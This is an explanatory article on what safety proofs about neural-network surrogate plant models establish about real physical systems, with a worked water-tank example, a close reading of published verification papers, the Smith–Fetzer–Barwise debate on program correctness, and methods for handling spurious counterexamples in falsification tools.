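# What a proof about a learned plant model establishes about the physical system

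## The plant, the controller and the network that stands in for the plant

Control engineering is about making physical systems behave as intended, such as keeping a car in its lane, a drone hovering or a tank from overflowing. Engineers call the physical system the plant, even when it is a patient whose blood sugar needs regulating, and the component that chooses its inputs the controller. At each step the controller measures the plant's state, meaning the few numbers that describe it at that moment, such as position and speed, and picks an input, such as a braking force. The plant's state changes in response, and the controller measures again. The plant and controller running together form the closed loop.

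Research on neural networks as controllers goes back to the 1960s, according to Everett's (2021) tutorial *Neural Network Verification in Control*. Better hardware and deeper networks have since revived the idea, but nobody can tell by inspecting a network's weights what it will do in a state it has not encountered, so engineers want proofs about its behavior. A theorem has to be about a mathematical object, so they prove it for a model of the physical plant, such as a car. In much recent work, that model is itself a neural network, called a surrogate, trained to predict the plant's next state from its current state and input. What a theorem about the surrogate establishes about the plant depends on how closely the two agree, which the theorem does not show.

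Take a tank that overflows when the water rises above 1.6 m. The tank is the plant, the water level is its state, and the controller works a valve and a drain. Suppose a surrogate of the closed loop, controller included, predicts

next level = 0.8 × level + 0.3,

with levels in metres and a starting level somewhere between 0 and 1 m. To prove anything one also needs a safety specification, the mathematical statement of which states or outcomes are acceptable. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models*, write theirs as a safe set: a function φ of the state, with the rule that φ must never rise above zero. For the tank, φ is the level minus 1.6.

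### Why a network takes the plant's place

One reason to use a network is that accurate equations for the plant can be hard to write down. Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, give racing cars, actuators with friction and soft robots as examples, and note that measurements of such systems are plentiful. The human body is even harder to model. Differential equations for how insulin lowers blood glucose have existed for decades, but Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020), in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, report limited success in fitting them to individual patients. The equations have many parameters that differ from person to person, and some of their state variables, such as the glucose concentration in a fictitious "remote chamber" of the body, are nearly impossible to measure. A network that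 predicts future glucose from past glucose and insulin readings avoids the need to estimate these parameters and variables.

The other reason concerns the proving software. Given a network, a set of inputs and a property, a verifier proves that the property holds for every input in the set, returns a counterexample, or stops without an answer (Everett's tutorial lists these outcomes as yes, no and unsure). Many verifiers work best on networks built from ReLU units, which pass a positive number through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear. Dai and colleagues translate it exactly into linear inequalities plus one on/off variable per unit, and an off-the-shelf optimiser can then search every case. If the controller and the plant are both ReLU networks, the whole closed loop has this form, and a tool that contains no physics can analyse it.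 Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, explicitly assume that a ReLU network represents the plant and that the verifier has that network in full.

A surrogate inside a proof is often only as accurate as the verifier can handle, which may be much less accurate than the data would allow. Dai and colleagues kept the mean squared error of most of their surrogates around one part in a million, but accepted about a hundred times that for a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) moving in three dimensions, because a more accurate network would have been too large for their solver. Wu and colleagues also used small networks, with two layers of eight ReLU units for a car in its lane and two layers of sixteen for a quadrotor with twelve state variables.

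### Where the surrogate came from

Surrogates are built from measurements of the physical plant, from a simulator, or from known equations, and the source determines how much a proof about the surrogate can establish about the plant.

Kushner and colleagues fitted their glucose networks to measurements from the at-home phase of a clinical trial. Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan, in *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks*, use networks learned from patient data to control the insulin dose. This approach avoids relying on an idealised model of physiology, but the network can then be checked only against more measurements, which depend on how the plant was run. People with type 1 diabetes take a large insulin dose before a meal and the meal raises their glucose, but the meal often goes unrecorded. A network trained on such data can wrongly learn that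 insulin raises blood sugar. Kushner and colleagues tested for this and found that standard training did produce networks that violate the basic relation between insulin and glucose, despite high prediction accuracy.

A less visible version of the same problem arises when a controller was already running while the data were collected. The controller reacts to noisy readings, so the plant's inputs correlate with the noise, which biases ordinary fitting methods. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) proposes a method to address this. It also helps to check where an experiment's data came from. In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) identify an unknown plant from recorded data and then certify a neural controller, allowing for perturbations in the data. Their method is meant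 for measurements, but they demonstrate it on numerical examples.

Checking a network against a simulator is easier than checking it against a real machine, because a simulator can be started from any state, including states no one would risk on the machine. For their pendulum, Dai and colleagues simulated many pairs of state and input and fitted a network to the results. Their simulator only solved the pendulum's textbook equations, so this case is close to the kind where the equations are known. A clearer example would be a network fitted to a large program that the verifier cannot analyse directly. One candidate is the UVa-Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials for new closed-loop insulin devices. A proof about such a network could extend to the simulator, given evidence that the two agree, but extending it to a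 patient would take a further argument that the simulator represents the patient well enough.

Known equations allow something stronger. Wei and Liu trained their networks on the equations of a unicycle-like vehicle, and Wu and colleagues approximated standard vehicle and quadrotor equations. Since the thing replaced is a formula, one can prove how far the network strays from it. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, introduced networks that carry such a certified bound, and Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, extended the approach to larger networks and to systems of up to seven dimensions. If f is the true formula, N the network and ε the bound, the requirement is

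$$\|f(x) - N(x)\| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in a chosen bounded region.}$$

The bound on the network's error must hold at every state in the region, but training error covers only the sampled states. To prove the bound, Mathiesen and colleagues divide the region into small boxes. In each box, they replace the plant's formula with a linear approximation and a guaranteed limit on the remainder, then use a verifier to check whether any state in the box violates the bound.

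But f is itself a model of an idealised quadrotor with a fixed mass and perfect motors, and the bound limits only how far the network can deviate from that model. The surrogates with the firmest proof of accuracy are trained without data from the machine, while those trained on such data have error figures only where someone took a measurement. Measuring the error and accounting for it in a safety proof is a separate subject.

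### From one step to k steps

A proof about the controller alone is the easier kind. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) uses the term open-loop verification for it. Such a proof shows that no input from a permissible set produces an output in a forbidden set. It could show, for example, that a controller never commands more than full throttle. That does little for safety, because an ordinary command can still lead to a collision a second later.

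To reason about the loop, the verifier chains two networks, the controller π and the surrogate F. From a state $s_0$, the controller outputs $\pi(s_0)$, and the surrogate gives the next state, $s_1 = F(s_0, \pi(s_0))$. Feeding $s_1$ back in gives $s_2$. Chaining k copies of the pair gives one deep network that maps a starting state to the state k steps later.

The verifier then processes a set of starting states at once. The reachable set consists of all the states the system can be in after k steps from any start in that set. Computing it exactly is usually infeasible, so the verifier computes a larger, simpler set, typically a box, that is guaranteed to contain it. If the box contains no unsafe states, neither does the reachable set. The crudest technique is interval arithmetic, which tracks only a lower and an upper limit for each quantity. In Wei and Liu's example, if x lies between 1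 and 2 and y between 3 and 4, then x − y lies between −3 and −1.

Limits of this kind can become much too wide. The tank's loop has two parts: the controller commands a change in level of 0.3 − 0.2 × level per step, and the surrogate of the tank adds that change to the current level. Starting levels run from 0 to 1 m, so the commands run from 0.1 to 0.3 m. If the software doesn't track which command goes with which level, it computes a range of 0.1 to 1.3 m for the next level, while the correct range is 0.3 to 1.1 m. The extra width comes from impossible pairings, such as a level of 1 m with the command for an empty tank. After three steps, the upper limit computed this way is 1.85 m, compared with a correct limit of 1.24 m. Because 1.85 m is over the rim, the verifier has to return "unsure".

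Everett reports errors for a small standard test plant with known linear equations and a neural controller. The error measures how much larger the computed box is than the smallest box around a set of sampled states. Analysing the controller and plant separately gave an error of 654,556. Analysing them together gave 1,590 in about the same computing time, and splitting the starting set into sixteen pieces reduced this to 34.

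All of these methods are sound, meaning that they never answer "yes" when the property fails for the object they analysed. A loose method may therefore fail to prove a property that holds, but it won't prove a false one. Testing lacks this guarantee, because a thousand sampled runs can all miss the bad one. Mathiesen and colleagues also call a surrogate sound, in a different sense. They add to the network's prediction every possible disturbance up to ε, so that the resulting system includes every path the original equations can take, and guarantees about it carry over to the equations. A sound verifier can also run on a surrogate with no such bound, but its "yes" is then a correct statement only about the network.

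### Some steps, or all of them

A k-step proof covers only the first k steps. Wu and colleagues verified their controllers for 80 steps of lane following, 50 steps for a car avoiding moving obstacles, and 15 steps for the three-dimensional quadrotor, which is 0.3 seconds of flight at 0.02 seconds per step. Sampled runs of the same controllers stayed safe for full episodes of 500 steps, which is encouraging test evidence but does not extend the proofs.

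A proof for all time usually relies on forward invariance. A set of states is forward invariant if a system inside it is always still inside it one step later, which means the system never leaves. Finding such a set can be difficult. Wei and Liu point out that the set of all currently acceptable states often fails, because a car can be far behind the one in front and still be closing so fast that no braking will prevent a crash. The proof needs a smaller set from which a safe input always exists. In their 100 collision-avoidance tasks, run inside the learned network, a controller with only the plain distance rule failed every time, partly because of how they chose the starting states, while a controller using the smaller set never failed.

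The search is harder for learned dynamics, and *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) says it is unclear how to construct a set that some controller can make invariant. Wu and colleagues chose finite horizons for a similar reason and concede that the guarantee is clearly weaker.

Dai and colleagues prove a result that holds for all time using a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number that is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. Because the number never rises, the states below any given value form an invariant set, provided that the verifier has checked the whole set. The verifier searches for the state that violates the Lyapunov conditions the most. If it finds no violation, the conditions hold; otherwise, it returns the violating state for use in further training.

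### A proof for the tank

The surrogate computes the next level as 0.8 × level + 0.3. A higher level always leads to a higher next level, so we only need to track the two ends of the starting range. A starting range of 0 to 1 m becomes 0.3 to 1.1 m after one step, then 0.54 to 1.18 m, then about 0.73 to 1.24 m. The upper end after k steps is 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.8^k. A verifier that stopped at k = 50 would show that the predicted level stays below 1.5 m for the first 50 steps, but not for later steps.

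The set of levels up to 1.5 m gives a bound that holds for all time. If the level is at most 1.5 m, the next predicted level is at most 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.3 = 1.5 m, so the set is forward invariant. Every starting level is at most 1 m and therefore in the set, so the predicted level never exceeds 1.5 m, which is 10 cm below the rim at 1.6 m.

The tank surrogate also has a Lyapunov function, the distance between the level and 1.5 m. Subtracting 1.5 from both sides of the surrogate gives next level − 1.5 = 0.8 × (level − 1.5). The distance therefore shrinks by a fifth at every step, and the predicted level settles at 1.5 m. The proof is sound, covers every allowed starting level and has no time limit, but it uses only the formula. It does not establish that the water in the real tank follows that formula.

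## Reading the theorem: which system does it describe?

The tank's proof is about a formula. Published proofs have the same shape, but the formula is harder to spot, because a paper's introduction is usually about cars or drones while its theorem is about a function called F. To find out which system a theorem describes, and whether anything ties that system to a machine, look up five things:

1. The transition function, the rule that turns the current state and input into the next state. It normally sits in the problem statement, near the words "we assume". The theorem is about this function, whatever the introduction was about.
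2. The starting set. Authors often print it only in an appendix, and it can be much smaller than the range in which the machine will operate.
3. The horizon, in steps and, where the authors give the length of a step, in seconds.
4. The safety specification, which the authors write in the model's own variables.
5. The system on which the authors ran their tests. Runs on the machine, in a simulator and in the surrogate are evidence for different things, and a column headed "empirical safety" can hold any of them.

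### One paper, read this way

Wu and colleagues trained neural controllers for five driving and drone-flight tasks. The transition function in their problem statement is a ReLU network, F. They call this assumption "very general" because such networks can represent many known systems "exactly or approximately". If the representation is approximate, a proof about F needs a certified error bound before it applies to the system's equations.

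All five tasks are of the approximate kind. In lane following, the network approximates the bicycle model, a standard set of equations that itself approximates a car as having one front wheel and one rear wheel.

The paper's appendix and code instructions do not let a reader put a number on the gap between F and the equations. The appendix to the first version, from May 2024, gives the number and size of the networks' layers, but not the training data, the region over which the networks were fitted, the loss or the error. The instructions that Wu and colleagues published with their code cover training the controller and running the verifier, but not fitting F. For the three-dimensional quadrotor, they follow the setup of Dai and colleagues, who did report an error, but they replace the leaky ReLU units (which let a small fraction of a negative number through) with ordinary ones, so the reported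 error is for a different network.

The starting sets and horizons are easier to find. The angles are in radians, and the appendix lists most of the other numbers without units.

| Task | Starting set | Steps verified | Controllers | ReLU layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | within 0.5 of the lane centre, angle within 0.2, speed 0 to 0.5 | 80 | 1 | 2 of 8 units |
| Vehicle avoidance | each position coordinate within 0.5 of the origin, angle within 0.2, speed 0 to 0.1 | 50 | 2 | 2 of 10 |
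| 2D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | horizontal position within 0.5, the other five variables within 0.1 | 50 (1 second) | 4 | 2 of 6 |
| 2D quadrotor, moving obstacles | the same | 50 (1 second) | 2 | 2 of 6 |
| 3D quadrotor | x within 0.5, y within 0.1, z from −0.5 to −0.3, the other nine variables within 0.05 | 15 (0.3 seconds) | more than 1 | 2 of 16 |

The speed limit in lane following is 5.0, so every car in the starting set is moving at a tenth of the limit or less. The theorem does not cover a car that joins the lane at a speed of 2. A reader also cannot convert the theorem's 80 steps into seconds, because the appendix gives a step length only for the quadrotors.

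For most tasks, Wu and colleagues could not verify one controller over the whole starting set. On the 3D quadrotor, a single controller could be verified for only 74.7% of that set. They trained extra controllers for the regions where verification failed, and a lookup table picks one according to the starting state. The theorem covers the controllers together with the table, so it also relies on the starting state being measured correctly.

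The verified horizon ends at the first step where the verifier can no longer prove every start safe. A few starts may actually fail there, or the verifier's boxes may have grown too wide, as they did for the tank. A short horizon therefore doesn't predict failure. In lane following, the five older training methods in the comparison reached verified horizons of only 7 or 8 steps, but more than 99.9% of the sampled starts stayed safe for 500 steps.

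The specification for vehicle avoidance consists of limits on speed and angle plus five square obstacles, each 0.1 across and moving along a known line at constant speed. The theorem does not cover a sixth obstacle or a change of course by any of the five. The proof checks the states only at each time step, so it does not cover what happens between steps.

Wu and colleagues also tested each task with sampled runs of 500 steps from ten million starting states, and they report no violations. They truncate their percentages instead of rounding them, so 100.0 means no failures. By the usual rule for zero failures in n trials, this gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 10 million starts fail, for starts drawn in the same way. The paper doesn't specify whether the runs used the network or the original equations, but its problem statement defines a trajectory through F, which suggests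 the network. If so, the first 80 steps of each lane-following run repeat what the proof already covers, and the remaining 420 are new evidence about the same network. If the runs used the equations, they would be useful evidence on the point that the proof leaves open.

The authors state one limitation, the finite horizon, and don't list the gap between the network and the plant. They also conclude that their approach achieves safety over whole episodes "in practice", which here refers to these sampled runs.

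### Putting the "if" back

The result becomes accurate about a car once it is a conditional. Let P be the plant's true transition function, π the controller as before, and R the set of all states that the network's closed loop can reach from the starting set in fewer than K steps. Then:

$$\text{if } P(s, \pi(s)) = F(s, \pi(s)) \text{ for every } s \in R, \text{ the plant is safe for } K \text{ steps.}$$

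This holds because the plant and the network start in the same state and agree there, so they are also in the same state after one step. That state is again in R or is the last state of the run. Repeating the argument K times shows that the plant follows the same path as the network, a path the verifier has already cleared. The plant and the network need to agree only on R.

Wu and colleagues' title limits their result to the model with the words "for Neural Network Dynamic Models". Their introduction omits that limit when it gives the example of a drone that must fly through obstacles with guaranteed safety for the first 50 steps. Everett omits it more openly. He observes that there is usually a gap between the models engineers use to design a controller and the systems they deploy, and his next sentence says that formal verification therefore gives "assurances that the real system will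 meet specifications". This shorthand is common among people who know what it leaves out, but a reader who has to approve a machine may not know.

Suppose a car starts from an allowed state and leaves its lane on step 30. If the theorem is read as conditional on the network matching the car, the accident doesn't contradict it. Provided the software ran as intended, the car's behavior must have differed from the network's prediction at some state along the way, and an engineer can search the log for that state. If the condition is dropped, the accident seems to refute a correct proof. People who trust the proof may then look for an exotic cause, when the network was probably wrong about the car.

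The engineer can also work out what to measure, and where, from the "if", but not from an unconditional "verified safe". For the tank, the engineer would set the water at various levels between 0 and 1.5 m and compare the next level with 0.8 × level + 0.3. For the car, the region to test is R, or the somewhat larger boxes that the verifier computed around it.

Wu and colleagues prove their theorem for a car that moves exactly as a network with two layers of eight ReLU units predicts. No real car does, so the theorem as stated supports no conclusion about one. To be useful to an engineer, it would have to assume only that the car's motion differs from the network's prediction by at most ε, and the proof would have to hold for any disturbance up to that size.

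### What two successors assume

In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption of known, deterministic dynamics. Two of them also worked on the 2024 paper, and they now call this assumption very strong. They train a network to predict an environment whose rules the method does not know, run the controller in that environment 1,000 times, and record the prediction errors. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, uses these errors to set a margin around each prediction that should contain the true state in 90% of runs. They then check, for 2,000 new starts, that every state inside the margins is safe.

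The result is a lower bound on the probability that the true environment stays safe for K steps. On CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the paper reports safety "with high probability" for at least 50 steps, while none of the controllers it compares against has a useful guarantee beyond 20. The horizon is of the same order as in 2024, so the progress is that the bound applies to the true environment.

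The formula for the probability takes the fraction of starts that pass, subtracts a correction for having only 2,000 of them, and multiplies by 0.9 and by 0.95. Even if every start passes, the result is (1 − 0.03) × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 83%. The theorem assumes 90% coverage for every fixed starting state, whereas conformal prediction alone guarantees 90% on average over the starts. It also assumes that future runs resemble the calibration runs, which came from simulated tasks.

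The guarantees in Shen and Chou's *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) are still conditional on the model. Shen and Chou compute reachable sets fast enough for a robot to use while it plans, for systems with up to 72 state variables, and some of their runs are on hardware. The planner recomputes the sets each time it replans, so the horizon is its look-ahead and there is no single K to compare with the other papers. They assume that the transition function, which is either a set of equations or a learned network, is available. They mention modelling errors, sensor errors and disturbances as reasons why the true state may differ from the estimate, but their problem statement represents all of these as a box around the current state and propagates that box through the learned model. The box does not include errors that the model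 makes at later steps, so even in the hardware runs the sets are certified for the model, not for the robot.

### Smith's and Fetzer's objections

This problem predates neural surrogates. On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack because its radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon. The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith opened *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a paper on nuclear war, with this case, and concluded that a proof that the station's software was correct would not have prevented the alarm.

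Smith's reason is that programmers write both the program and its specification in terms of a model of the world. A proof of correctness compares the program with the specification, so it can establish only that two descriptions agree. He illustrates this with a program that should split a number C into two factors, under the specification A × B = C. A program that always returns 1 and C meets the specification but is useless. Smith wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency". The proof doesn't cover the relation between the model and the world, and he held that nobody had a theory of that relation. Simulation doesn't help, because a simulator is built on a model too. If the ten million sampled runs were runs of the network, they have the same limitation.

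The philosopher James Fetzer went further than Smith in *Program Verification* (1988). He argued that we can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but can only gather evidence about programs, because they cause events in physical machines. He concluded that a completely reliable, generally applicable method of guaranteeing what programs will do is "not even a theoretical possibility". Smith thought such proofs were useful, mainly because writing one forces people to spell out their model, but he objected to what people called them.

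The best reply came from the logician Jon Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. He grants that a proof about a machine is a conditional, and that one usually cannot prove its "if" part. But he points out that all applied mathematics is like this, and astronomers still compute orbits even though the solar system is not a set of equations. He warns against what he calls the Fallacy of Identification, which is forgetting that the model is distinct from the thing it models. As long as one remembers this, the theorem is useful, and how much one may rely on it depends on the evidence that the model fits.

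In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, McCarthy (1989) distinguishes two specifications for a program that clears aircraft to land, and the distinction suits controllers well. One concerns the program's inputs and outputs, such as never clearing a second aircraft before the first has left the runway, and can be proved from the program's text alone. The other is that the aircraft land safely, which can be proved only within a mathematical theory of how pilots and aircraft behave. A surrogate is such a theory, and without one nobody could state a theorem about collisions.

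### How far this applies to a fitted network

Some who replied to Fetzer argued that the gap between a chip and its mathematical description is too small to matter, and Barwise agrees that models of computers are unusually good. That argument doesn't extend to a surrogate. A chip maker designs each gate to behave like its logical function and discards the ones that don't, whereas a surrogate is fitted to a plant that already exists and may be kept small so that the verifier can handle it. Barwise himself warned that models of a program's surroundings are much worse than models of the computer. In a closed-loop proof, those surroundings include the plant, so his confidence extends to the controller's software but not to the plant model.

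So Fetzer is right about certainty, and more obviously right here than in the case he discussed, because everyone knows in advance that a fitted network doesn't match the plant exactly. But his pessimism about verification doesn't follow. Without the proof, an engineer has to test the closed loop over long runs, including from starting states that might lead to a crash. With a proof that allows the plant to differ from the model by some tolerance, the engineer only has to check that single steps stay within that tolerance inside a known region. How much easier that is depends heavily on the number of state variables. Ten test values per variable make 1,000 combinations for lane following, which has three variables, and a trillion for the 3D quadrotor, which has twelve. Nobody will cover the quadrotor's region by measurement alone, so the reply to Fetzer is weaker there.

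Smith's argument needs one amendment. He wrote about models that exist mostly in the designers' heads, and complained that one never gets to examine them directly. A surrogate is stored in a file, so we can run it on a measured state and input and subtract its prediction from what the plant did next. The difference measures the relation between model and plant at that point. Smith thought this relation had no theory, and it still has none, but we now have measurements of it at the points someone has checked.

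The lane-following network describes the car with three variables: distance from the lane's centre, angle and speed. A team could measure the network's error at a thousand well-chosen states on a dry road, find it tiny at all of them, and still not know the error on ice, because none of the three variables represents the road surface.

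## Testing a counterexample: does the failure belong to the plant or to the network?

When a verifier cannot prove a property, it sometimes returns a counterexample, meaning a starting state from which the surrogate breaks the specification. Suppose someone had fitted the tank's surrogate slightly differently and arrived at

next level = 0.8 × level + 0.35.

From 1 m, this version of the surrogate predicts a level of 1.59 m after seven steps and 1.62 m after eight, which is over the 1.6 m rim. If the real tank follows 0.8 × level + 0.3, its level is at 1.42 m after eight steps and never rises above 1.5 m. The counterexample is then spurious, because the surrogate is pessimistic and predicts an overflow that does not happen in the plant.

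The surrogate's one-step error is 5 cm, but each step keeps 80% of the error so far and adds another 5 cm, so by step 8 the prediction is 21 cm too high.

Gaps in a network's training data can also produce false counterexamples. Most recorded runs of a plant are safe, so the data usually cover little of the region where failures occur. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, point out that the model may be inaccurate there, so a search for failures can return one that the system does not have. The search also makes such errors easier to hit, because it looks for the worst prediction in the whole set, which may well be a mistake.

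### Replaying the failure

To find out which kind of failure it is, run the same case on the plant, or on a simulator that the team trusts:

1. Run the surrogate itself from the returned state. If it doesn't fail there, the verifier has made a rounding error.
2. Check that the starting state and any outside signals, such as wind or a driver's requests, are ones the specification allows.
3. Put the plant in that starting state, apply the same outside signals and let the controller run. The controller has to respond to the plant's own states. Feeding in the commands that it chose in the surrogate would test something else, because it might choose different ones on the plant from the second step on.
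4. If the plant violates the specification, the counterexample is real and the controller has to change. If the plant stays safe, the counterexample is spurious.
5. In both cases, find the first step at which the plant and the prediction clearly differ.

The last step matters even when the failure is real, because the plant may fail later than predicted or in another way. In that case the controller is unsafe and the surrogate is also wrong. In one counterexample from Kötz and colleagues, the surrogate formula predicted a violation by a margin of 2.13, and the system violated the specification by 2.01, so the two agreed well, at least along this run.

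One safe replay of a counterexample is enough to attribute the failure to the network only if the plant does exactly the same thing each time. If noise affects the outcome, ten safe replays are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure probability of up to 26%.

Checking whether an input is allowed can be the hardest part. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (Jodat, Chandar and colleagues, 2023) uses "spurious" for a different problem, a failure caused by an invalid test input. Jodat and colleagues tested an aircraft autopilot that should reach a chosen altitude within 500 seconds. In some failing runs, the nose pointed steeply down and there was almost no throttle for the first 300 seconds. The aircraft really does fail to climb in those runs, but according to its handbook, pilots shouldn't expect it to climb that way. Such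 a failure calls for correcting the list of allowed inputs or adding a safeguard against pilots who do this. Jodat and colleagues add that engineers often don't know all the assumptions about a system's surroundings, so it can be hard to tell whether an input is valid.

### Excluding the point

After a spurious counterexample, one can leave the surrogate unchanged and exclude that point from the rest of the search. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) describes a tool that does this. The tool, FLEXIFAL, is a falsification tool, meaning it searches for a failing run instead of trying to prove that there is none.

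FLEXIFAL first simulates many runs with random starting states and input signals. It then trains a ReLU network on these runs to predict the state at a given time directly from the starting state and the whole input signal, so errors don't build up from step to step. Most of the networks have five or six hidden layers of up to 512 units. FLEXIFAL then searches the network for an input that leads to an unsafe state, using either a verifier or an adversarial attack, which follows the network's gradient towards an unsafe output. It runs the simulator on the input it finds. If the simulated run is safe, it removes that combination of starting state, signal and time from the permitted set and searches again, for up to an hour.

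Kundu and colleagues tried this on 37 test problems. The neural route only handles specifications of the form "never enter this region", which leaves 24 problems. It found real failures in 14 of them, and the attack ran out of time or memory on the other ten. One of the 14 is an adaptive cruise controller for a line of cars. None of 2,000 random simulations of it ended in a collision, but the attack on the network led to a real collision in all ten runs, after at most three spurious ones.

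They also report the largest number of spurious counterexamples that the tool had to exclude before it found a real one. For six of the 14 problems the number is zero with both search methods. The others are:

| Problem | Attack: successful runs out of 10 | Attack: most exclusions | Verifier: successful runs out of 10 | Verifier: most exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tanks, first specification | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
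| Oscillator, third | 10 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Navigation, first | 5 | 3 | none | – |
| Navigation, second | 7 | 2 | none | – |
| Navigation, third | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 10 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Automatic transmission, first | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Automatic transmission, sixth (c) | 2 | 1 | none | – |

These are maxima over the successful runs, so they don't show what share of counterexamples were spurious, and they leave out the runs in which the tool never found a real failure.

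Excluding single points works if the network is wrong in a few isolated places, but it would do badly on the pessimistic tank. With a horizon of eight steps, every start above about 0.86 m overflows in the surrogate, and with twelve steps every start does. After the tool excluded 1 m, the search could return 0.999 m, and it could continue with nearby points until the hour ran out. Excluding a whole neighbourhood would be faster but could discard a real failure nearby.

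FLEXIFAL's second method, which found failures in 33 of the 37 problems, replaces the network with a decision tree. The tree predicts from the initial state and the input signal how close a run comes to violating the specification. The branch with the worst prediction defines a region by a few inequalities, and the tool simulates random runs from that region. Every failure the tool reports this way comes from the simulator, so none needs a replay. This crude model was better at finding failures than the network, and it trained in seconds, while the networks took between six minutes and more than four hours.

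### Refitting the surrogate

The alternative to exclusion is to train on the replay. For the tank, the replay from 1 m gives eight observed steps, such as 1.00 to 1.10 and 1.10 to 1.18. Someone who knows that the rule is a straight line can recover its slope, 0.8, and its intercept, 0.3, from two of them. A network does not have the straight-line form built in, so the new data may correct it only near the replayed run.

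*Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models* (Menghi, Nejati and colleagues, 2019) presents ARIsTEO, a tool for models that are too slow to test directly. Its example is a satellite model that takes about 84 minutes to simulate one day. ARIsTEO simulates the model once, fits a fast surrogate to that run, and tests the surrogate hundreds of times. When the surrogate fails, the tool replays the test on the original model. If the original model does not fail, the tool adds the new run to the data, refits the surrogate and starts again.

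Menghi and colleagues compared ARIsTEO with S-Taliro, an established tool that runs the original model for every test, on five small public models with 100 repetitions for each setting. ARIsTEO found a violation in about 48% of its runs and S-Taliro in about 24%. (Menghi and colleagues describe this as 23.9% more violations, but that figure is the difference in percentage points.) The results varied widely between models. On a model of an automatic transmission, ARIsTEO found a violation in 85% to 100% of runs, against 4% to 13% for S-Taliro, while on two smart-home models both tools usually found none. Menghi and colleagues suggest that those two were hard to approximate because they have more outputs and shorter runs. They don't report how many of the failures found on the surrogate did not occur in the original model.

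On the satellite, ARIsTEO looked for violations of three requirements, such as never pointing more than 2 degrees away from the target. It found a violation of each at the first attempt, taking about four hours each time, so the surrogate's first predicted failure was real in all three cases. S-Taliro found none in four hours, but it had time for only one or two simulations.

Kötz and colleagues also refit the surrogate in their method, FalConN. The surrogate is a neural ODE, a network that outputs how fast the state is changing, and a numerical solver computes a run from that output. Symbolic regression then searches for a short formula that approximates the network, because an optimiser can work much faster with a formula. The optimiser uses the formula to find the input signal that should break the specification by the widest margin, and the method runs this signal on the original system.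 If the system stays within its specification, the method adds the run to the data and retrains the network from scratch.

The test system was a simulated controller that holds a magnet at a requested height above a coil, and each attempt allowed up to ten experiments. For two specifications, the method found a real violation in all ten attempts, after an average of 3.0 and 2.4 experiments. For the third, it succeeded in six attempts, after an average of 4.8. FReaK, an earlier tool that also refits a surrogate, succeeded in all ten attempts on the third specification but needed more than 160 experiments on average. These results come from one system, so it's unclear how far the advantage extends.

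The most common reason for a further round was that the optimiser stopped without finding a solution, so an average of three experiments doesn't mean that two counterexamples were spurious. Sometimes the optimiser's unfinished answer broke the specification on the original system anyway. Kötz and colleagues call these cases flukes and don't count them, because they want to measure how well the method works. An engineer should keep them, since the system did fail.

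Kundu and colleagues and Menghi and colleagues both chose their surrogates by how well they led to real failures, not by how accurate they were. Menghi and colleagues chose a linear formula for their tool, ARIsTEO, from candidates that included neural networks. Choosing this way is sensible for finding bugs, but it provides no evidence that the surrogate is accurate. The surrogate's error should be measured before anyone uses it in a safety proof.

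### Why the same loop can prove safety for an abstraction

The loop of checking a simple model, replaying the failure and improving the model is older than neural surrogates. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues introduced it for programs in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), where they called the false alarms "spurious". Menghi and colleagues say that it inspired ARIsTEO, which uses a different kind of simple model.

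An abstraction groups many states of the system into one and keeps every transition that any of them could make. Suppose the tank's next level is known to be exactly 0.8 × level + 0.3, and the abstraction groups the levels into three bands of 0 to 0.6 m, 0.6 to 1.2 m and 1.2 to 1.8 m. From the middle band the next level lies between 0.78 and 1.26 m, so the abstraction must include a transition from the middle band to the top one. The top band includes levels above the rim, so the abstraction allows an overflow.

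Replaying this on the rule shows that no run from an allowed start gets that high, so the overflow is spurious. Splitting the top band at the rim removes it. From levels between 1.2 and 1.6 m, the next level is between 1.26 and 1.58 m, which is in the same band. No arrow now leads over the rim, and every run of the tank follows some path of arrows, so the tank governed by this rule never overflows.

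Kroening, Groce and Clarke build this condition into the first step of the loop, where the abstraction "safely abstracts" the program "by construction". The flow chart in RWTH Aachen's lecture slides *Static Program Analysis* (2011) therefore goes directly to "verification successful" if the property holds in the abstraction.

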